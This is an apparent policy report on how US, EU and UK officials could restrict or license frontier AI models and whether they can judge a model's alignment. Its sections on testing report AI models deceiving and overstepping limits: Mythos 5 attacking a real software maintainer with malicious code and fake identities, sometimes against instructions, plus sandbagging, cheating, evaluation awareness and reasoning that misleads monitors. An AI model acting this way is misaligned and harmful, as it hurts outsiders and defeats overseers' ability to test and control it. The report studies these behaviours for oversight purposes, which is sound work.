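A disaster would probably push Congress towards whichever bill was ready. The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model like the one that had caused the disaster, because they could argue that the danger was imminent. It would be much harder to use against the next model, which might have passed every test. The MONITOR Act could cover both models, but it has far less Republican support than the original FRONTIER Act had, and legislators in a hurry tend to choose the bill with the most votes.

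## Legal powers to block, condition or recall a model

Until Congress passes one of these bills, US officials who want to stop a model have to rely on laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's models, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had the authority. The European Union has a power designed for AI models, which became enforceable in August, but the United Kingdom has no equivalent.

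### How export control can reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains most of the definitions a company needs to work out whether it must ask permission:

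1. The company checks whether the rules cover the item. They cover almost anything in the United States and American-made items anywhere, but not software or information that someone has already published.
2. It checks whether it is exporting the item. Sending something out of the country is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this *deemed export* as a shipment to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
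3. It checks whether the export needs a licence, since many do not. A licence is necessary if the item is on a control list for that destination, if the company knows of a forbidden use or user, or if BIS tells the company to get one.

If an engineer in California shows controlled chip technology to an Indian colleague on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India by their employer, even if the technology never leaves the building.

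BIS can require a company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which is private, takes effect at once and needs no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce can therefore act alone and within hours. Wilfully ignoring a licence requirement is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

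Governments can also use the same tool to set conditions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place.

### The two provisions behind the June directive

The original letter of 12 June imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The letter cited two legal provisions, but both have gaps.

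Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials then review applications with a presumption of denial. A model that is good at finding software flaws would interest Russia's GRU. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the finding of risk had some factual basis in the public record.

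But the letter applied to every foreigner in every country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries this way. The government could reply that a Russian officer can open an account in Canada, though that is a better argument for checking users carefully than for banning all Canadians.

It is also unclear what evidence officials had. Kessler testified that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI is the part of the department that makes such assessments. But Anthropic has reported that CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

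50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, such as by informing a person that an export needs a licence. According to the text published by FindLaw, this applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that the directive had not gone through an interagency review. Unless officials had already identified the technology, the department probably skipped a step the statute requires.

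### Whether using a model exports it

A more basic problem with both provisions is that they apply only if something is exported or transferred. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, a prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights (its numerical parameters) stay on those servers.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use ordinary commercial software on an American server was not an export, as long as the users could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS distinguished a "release" of technology from potential access to it. A user who never sees the model's weights, design or source code has probably not received a release.

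The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code that people can read and computers run as object code that people mostly cannot. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty. Under the rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make a model's answers one. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export, but a Fable user in Paris does not receive object code either.

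Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and thought the answer depended on what officials were trying to control:

- *The weights* fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, including researchers who might be needed to fix the model.
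- *Dangerous answers* might count as technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working code for a cyberattack could qualify.
- *Any use of the model* is the most doubtful category. To justify a ban this broad, the Commerce Department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users.

On this view, the directive's legality depends partly on how serious the bypass was, which Anthropic and the administration disagree about. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricted the models without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The department could have written a rule that was easier to defend.

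In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that current law does not cover such use. The bill is modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers, and only the House had passed this one.

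BIS published a rule on remote access in November, but it did not settle the question about models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The licence applies to the chips, which cross borders, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position but does not completely overturn it.

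The November rule also deleted the control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Officials who want to restrict another model therefore have no published rule to apply and would probably send another private letter. Mayer Brown instead suggests a temporary listing with technical thresholds that every developer could read.

### A lawsuit that ended too soon

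Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

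The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement seven days later, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the question.

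The government could do the same thing again without facing a final ruling, since few lawsuits finish in 18 days. A judge can suspend a government order much sooner, but the first court order against the Pentagon's measures still came 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual form of court review, so a company has to show that an order broke the statute or the Constitution, not just that it was unreasonable.

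A doubtful power can still influence developers who do not want to test it. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Even if courts accepted the Commerce Department's reading of the law, export controls would not restrict Americans' use of an American product. The June directive worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities. A developer that had verified every customer's citizenship could comply with the same directive and keep selling the model to Americans in the United States, where a misaligned model would be just as dangerous.

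The other limit is that the rules exclude published software, so they no longer cover a model's weights once a developer has put them online for anyone to copy. The US government's fastest legal tool is therefore least useful against open-weight models, which are also the ones developers cannot recall.

### Other American powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Sanctions can take effect the day the government announces them. The Treasury already uses the law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so in that respect it fits remote use better than export control does. But it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Most importantly, it could not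 stop an American developer from serving American customers.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exemption for informational materials as a limit that the export regulations lack. But Section 4817 contains the same exemption, so the Commerce Department would have to deal with it whenever it relied on that section.

The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president make a company put government orders ahead of its other work. It also lets officials demand information about an industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The act could help officials learn about a dangerous model or obtain it, but it doesn't clearly let them forbid the model's release. Officials might try to use their authority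 over scarce materials and services to divert computing power from a developer, but that would require a very broad reading of the law.

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take a company to court over unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. To establish that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A deception case requires a misleading claim. The FTC cannot require companies to get approval before releasing a model, and its cases usually take months or years.

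The Pentagon's supply-chain designation is narrower still, since it does not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public.

### The European Union's recall power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also aims to retrieve it from people who already have it or disable it for them. The Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

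A case would normally begin with a request for documents. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by alerting the office to a concrete, identifiable risk. The office may then hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safety measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, which would put a condition on deployment instead of banning it.

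Before imposing a measure, the Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can shorten or skip that period in an emergency. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A European recall would therefore probably take weeks or months, whereas Anthropic's models were offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter.

The article uses the word "request", but if a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so a developer willing to pay the fine could keep the model running while the case continued.

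The power applies only to models on the EU market. It does not cover a model that its developer uses solely for research before release, and the Act excludes military and national-security uses.

The AI Office's known actions so far, requests for information and an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, are early steps in a procedure that can end in a recall. Four months is too short a time to tell whether the Commission would order one.

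### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 without using any AI law. On 20 March a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The regulator cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model, the absence of age checks, and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian users rather than risk a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

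On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to do. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after it became unavailable. By then OpenAI had published a clearer privacy notice, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and begun asking users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, which OpenAI contested in court.

OpenAI told the Garante that it was technically impossible to correct the model's false statements about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante accepted this and let the service return. The US government reached a similar compromise over Fable 5's safeguards. In both cases, officials acted quickly and then settled for what the developer could do.

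The Garante's order shows that a single national authority can remove a leading AI product from its country's market within a day or so. But the Garante would have had no legal ground to act against a chatbot that handled personal data lawfully, however dangerous it was in other ways.

### What British officials can order

UK AISI, Britain's best-known AI body, has no power to stop a model or delay its release. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and it can publish worrying results or report them to ministers. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has not given any authority a general power to keep one off the market.

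Several regulators can act on narrower grounds:

- The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as the Garante did. In October 2023 it threatened to do this to Snap over a chatbot called My AI, because Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment, and My AI stayed available throughout.
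- Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to cut off access to an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. The act is concerned with illegal content and the protection of children.
- Ministers can block the purchase of an AI company on national-security grounds under a 2021 law, but a developer does not need to sell itself to release a model.

The government also has a much broader emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make temporary regulations if an event threatening serious damage to human welfare has happened or is about to happen, and existing law is not enough. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so they might allow ministers to shut down a model that was attacking hospitals. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government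 did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and would find it very hard to justify using it against a model that had caused no harm.

### A model with no known fault

Suppose a developer releases a model that has passed every available test. It has not leaked data, helped an attacker or misled a customer, but nobody can show that it is aligned. The table lists what officials would have to establish before they could act.

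| Power | What officials must establish | Is the lack of proof of safety enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US export control | A risk that the model will help certain foreign militaries' intelligence bodies, or a place among emerging technologies essential to security | No |
| US emergency economic powers | An extraordinary threat from abroad | No |
| Defense Production Act | A need of national defence | No |
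| US consumer-protection law | Deception, or likely injury to consumers | Only if the developer claimed to have proof |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the developer's duties, or a serious and substantiated concern about risk | Possibly |
| EU data-protection law | A breach of the rules on personal data | No |
| UK emergency regulations | Serious damage that has happened or is about to happen | No |

American officials could still restrict an unverifiable model for another reason, such as its skill at hacking or biology. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding which models to control. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they could not get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, any sensitive ability is enough, and nearly every frontier model has at least one.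 The second approach would let the Commerce Department restrict almost any unverifiable frontier model, if courts accepted the department's view of exports.

That would be a fragile way to deal with misalignment. The developer could filter the sensitive answers or exclude foreign users, and officials would lose their stated reason for the restriction even though they understood the model's aims no better. An incremental-risk approach would be weaker still, because a model that was no more capable than its rivals would go unrestricted even if it was the only misaligned one.

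Consumer-protection law creates an odd incentive, because a developer could face a deception case for advertising its model as proven safe, but not for openly admitting that it could not verify the model's alignment.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering a lack of proof that a model is aligned. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent among the risks to consider. The Commission could argue that a developer that cannot tell whether its model is aligned has not adequately assessed the risk. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, supports this argument because its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty.

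The developer would answer that it had used the best methods available and that the law cannot demand methods nobody has invented. The wording of Article 93 could support either side. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission order the harsher step with less evidence. A court would probably resist that reading, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and might ask for some sign that this particular model was dangerous.

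The GDPR avoids this problem for personal data because it requires companies to be able to show that they comply. OpenAI had to explain why its data processing was lawful, and the Garante did not have to prove that ChatGPT had harmed anyone in Italy. None of these governments has a law that clearly requires developers to show that a model is aligned.

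## Whether officials could tell that a system is unverified

If a law required developers to show that their models are aligned, officials would still have to judge whether a developer had done so. Developers employ most of the specialists and know far more about their own models than any government does, so many people doubt that officials could make that judgment. How much this gap in expertise matters depends on what officials have to find out.

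### Three judgements about a model

An official might conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, that it is misaligned, or that nobody has shown it to be aligned. People often confuse these conclusions, but each requires different evidence.

Dangerous abilities are the easiest to test for. If a model solves a hacking problem on a practice network without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have got the best out of the model, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. UK AISI found that models' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power, and it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

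Misalignment is harder to test for than abilities because it concerns what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, and testers can observe only a small sample of those chances. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem.

Showing that misbehavior is rare takes many test runs, even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it does nothing wrong in 300 runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in less than about 1% of similar runs, which could still mean 10,000 failures in a million. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

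An official does not need to know anything about a model's aims to conclude that nobody has shown it to be aligned. The official works out what evidence would be needed, asks the developer for it, and reports honestly what is missing. A misaligned model cannot prevent this conclusion by behaving well in tests, because good behaviour there is not enough to show alignment.

A system that is merely *unverified*, meaning that nobody has yet shown it is safe, might need only more work from its developer. Today's frontier models are also unverifiable for alignment, and officials could establish this largely from what developers and government testers have already published. But this is true of every frontier model, so it does not help an official identify the one most likely to be misaligned.

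### What the government testers measure

| Tester | Resources | Access to models | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | About $15 million this year | Voluntary agreements, before and after release | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| NSA (US) | Secret | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Cyber ability, on classified benchmarks |
| UK AISI | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | Voluntary agreements, but the White House wants US agencies to test first | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, safeguards, alignment |

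The NSA's benchmarks cover only hacking. CAISI has a broader remit but little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that its $15 million is made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP considers this too little for the work the administration has given CAISI. Representative Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At the ratio in the table, UK AISI has a little under $90 million.

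By late September the Commerce Department had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording fits dangerous abilities, which a tester can demonstrate, much better than it fits a lack of evidence that a system is aligned. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September. No team is devoted to alignment, although one studies reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

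CAISI has people who understand the problem. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the best in Washington, and that its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June recall, with little effect on the decision.

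Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months. Between Burns's removal and that report, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Republican senator Ted Budd raised the matter with two White House officials in June in *CAISI Letter* (Budd 2026). UK AISI has since published an assessment of Kimi K3 done jointly with CAISI, so the halt may not have covered Chinese models.

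UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it does more work on alignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one kind of misbehaviour in one setting.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the institute and left in early 2024, has called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Krueger left before the institute did most of its current work on alignment, but even with that work, it is still hard to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in a test.

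### A hacking test that exposed misalignment

UK AISI found its clearest evidence of misalignment by accident. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability, in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on a security challenge that they had to solve on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

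In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in one run and Mythos 5 did it in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

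UK AISI is a government tester with far more money than CAISI, but it took up to three days to notice the behaviour in its own experiment. The behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. UK AISI then stopped the runs within an hour.

The test conditions encouraged some of this behaviour. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and a faulty task description sometimes implied that no permitted solution existed. But the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

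Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, which suggested that it might not have known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the moment before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

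After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A tester who relied on interviews would have judged these models much safer than they were.

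The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It gave more bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated than any other model did, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and none for treating the maintainer as real. This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

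Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behaviour was.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
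| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5's result should reassure an official more. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have gone ahead. All of these results come from cyber challenges, and nobody knows how far they apply to other work.

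### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

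For evaluation awareness alone to explain the fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have had to recognise about 98% of the runs as tests. This rough estimate assumes that it was as ready to attack as Mythos 5 when it took a situation to be real, and never attacked when it recognised a test. Because 98% is so high, better training may well explain some of the fall. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so researchers cannot measure awareness precisely from that reasoning.

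In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway, since some models also say they are in a simulation when they are in real use. Mythos 5 had made that mistake about a real person. Officials should therefore take bad behaviour seriously even when a model suspects a test, but give good behaviour much less weight then.

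More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite precautions.

The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on models' written reasoning, so their methods may reveal less about later models.

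Researchers would depend less on a model's behaviour if they could see what it was computing. Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as part of its monitoring. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. If the developer cannot verify alignment by looking inside its own model, a government with less access is unlikely to be able to.

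### What only the developers know

Government testers usually examine a model shortly before release, when its developer may already have been using it internally for months. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Officials who saw only finished products would have learned of this from the press.

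Developers also hold the evidence that would explain a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for completing tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of the training. After earlier incidents in its own testing, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as severe. No outside body could have done that search without the company's records. An official who doubted the result would need to know how often Claude misses such cases.

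For the October analysis, both companies gave UK AISI full access to their models' reasoning and let it run the models without cyber filters. A tester with only a customer's account could not have done the same work. The developers can withdraw this access at any time, and in practice the US government can too.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the reports also covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6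 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

The official's reason makes sense for hacking. If a model can find security flaws in American banks, the US government has good reason to want them fixed before staff from another country, even an ally, use the model. The reason makes less sense for alignment, because a model's alignment is not a secret that Britain could exploit. The American agencies that now test first concentrate on cyber ability, so a model could go on sale before the government body best placed to notice misalignment had seen it.

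The request did not keep UK AISI from getting access for long. UK AISI's 23 October analysis included both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it had privileged access to them within weeks. But by then Opus 5.5 had been on sale for up to a month. UK AISI could not have known on release day that Opus 5.5 would turn out to be the best behaved of the eight models.

### Judging the developer's evidence

Officials do not have to find misalignment themselves if the law requires the developer to submit a safety case and treats the system as unverified when the case is missing or inadequate. If they did have to find it, these difficulties would be a decisive objection. Frances Kelsey of the FDA held back thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate, and she did not need to run better trials herself to do so.

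Officials would first ask what kind of argument the developer was making. The simplest is an argument from inability, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. UK AISI published a template for this argument in 2024. It worked for weaker models, and reviewers can check it by testing the model's abilities, but a developer could not use it to rule out cyberattacks by a model like Mythos 5.

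A developer could instead make a control argument, which claims that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model were misaligned. This might show that a system is safe enough for a particular use without establishing whether it is aligned. Reviewers can test parts of the argument, and UK AISI already has a team that tries to defeat AI companies' internal monitors. Reviewers would need to check whether a monitor still works when the model's reasoning makes a harmful action look acceptable, as Mythos 5's reasoning did.

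If the restrictions are not strong enough, the developer has to argue that the model is aligned, and no developer can yet complete that argument. A reviewer can find the gap without special equipment by asking how the developer knows that the model will behave as well in use as it did in tests. The argument is incomplete if the answer relies on the tests, on the model's statements or on interpretability tools that the developer does not fully trust.

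Developers already collect some of this evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Officials could ask OpenAI to show them that evidence.

A developer could hide a gap in a safety case among thousands of pages, or leave out a bad result. Reviewers therefore need the right to see raw transcripts and training records, and testers skilled enough to repeat a sample of the developer's experiments. They do not need a larger testing programme than the developer's.

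This would take a modest number of staff. If five developers each submit a model every two and a half months, there will be 24 cases a year. If each case takes 80 weeks of one person's work, the total is 1,920 weeks, or about 43 reviewers each working 45 weeks a year. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $13 million a year. This is nearly all of CAISI's present budget but only a small part of the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind.

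Busy periods would be harder to staff. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on the same day in September. If each review takes 80 person-weeks, finishing all three in four weeks would take 60 people. An agency with 43 reviewers would have to take longer or check less, and a developer with a launch date would press it to check less.

The reviewers would need to understand how developers train models, how to design experiments and how a model might mislead its testers. Few people have these skills, and AI companies pay more for them. Reviewers would also need protection from their own government, because an honest one would currently have to write that no American frontier model has been shown to be aligned, including those the armed forces use. The administration has already removed one director of CAISI within days and reportedly stopped the centre from publishing its findings. The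 centre's mission statement also includes defending American AI against burdensome foreign regulation.

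## Licensing when no one can certify alignment

Under licensing, a developer may not deploy a model until an authority approves it. A reviewer who finds that nobody has shown the model to be aligned still has to decide whether to approve it.

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. Licensing puts the burden on the developer but leaves the standard open, and the standard matters more when a system can't be verified. No frontier model could meet a standard that required proof of alignment, but a standard of reasonable efforts would let any careful developer pass, even one that had built a misaligned model.

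When proof is unavailable, the authority can refuse everything, approve models on weaker evidence, or approve them for limited uses.

Refusing every new model would keep new misaligned ones off the market, but customers would go on using older models, which are no better verified and may behave worse. In UK AISI's simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. If officials had stopped approving models between the two, customers would still be using Mythos 5. A consistent policy would have to recall existing models too, which would be much harder to defend to the people using them.

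Approving on weaker evidence avoids this, but the licence then means only that the model passed the available tests.

For limited uses, the developer can rely on a control argument instead of showing that the model is aligned. An authority might let a model draft letters that a person checks, but not run a hospital's computers. The FDA (2026) is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments in August. Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same product can draft letters and run a hospital's computers, and customers can easily move it from one job to the other.

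### What the proposals would let officials refuse

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an FDA-style approval system for AI. But many proposals that sound like licensing would not let officials refuse a model merely because the evidence was inconclusive.

Markus Anderljung and his co-authors set out an early version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Developers would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, since thieves might steal a model before release or its developer might already be using it internally. The paper considered licensing excessive for the models of 2023 and warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards and hamper safety research. It suggested four categories:

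- *No severe risk*: no special restrictions.
- *No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty*: release with careful monitoring and limits on who can obtain the model's weights.
- *Some severe risks, but some safe uses*: release with safeguards such as identity checks and banned applications.
- *Severe risks that nobody can reduce with enough confidence*: no release.

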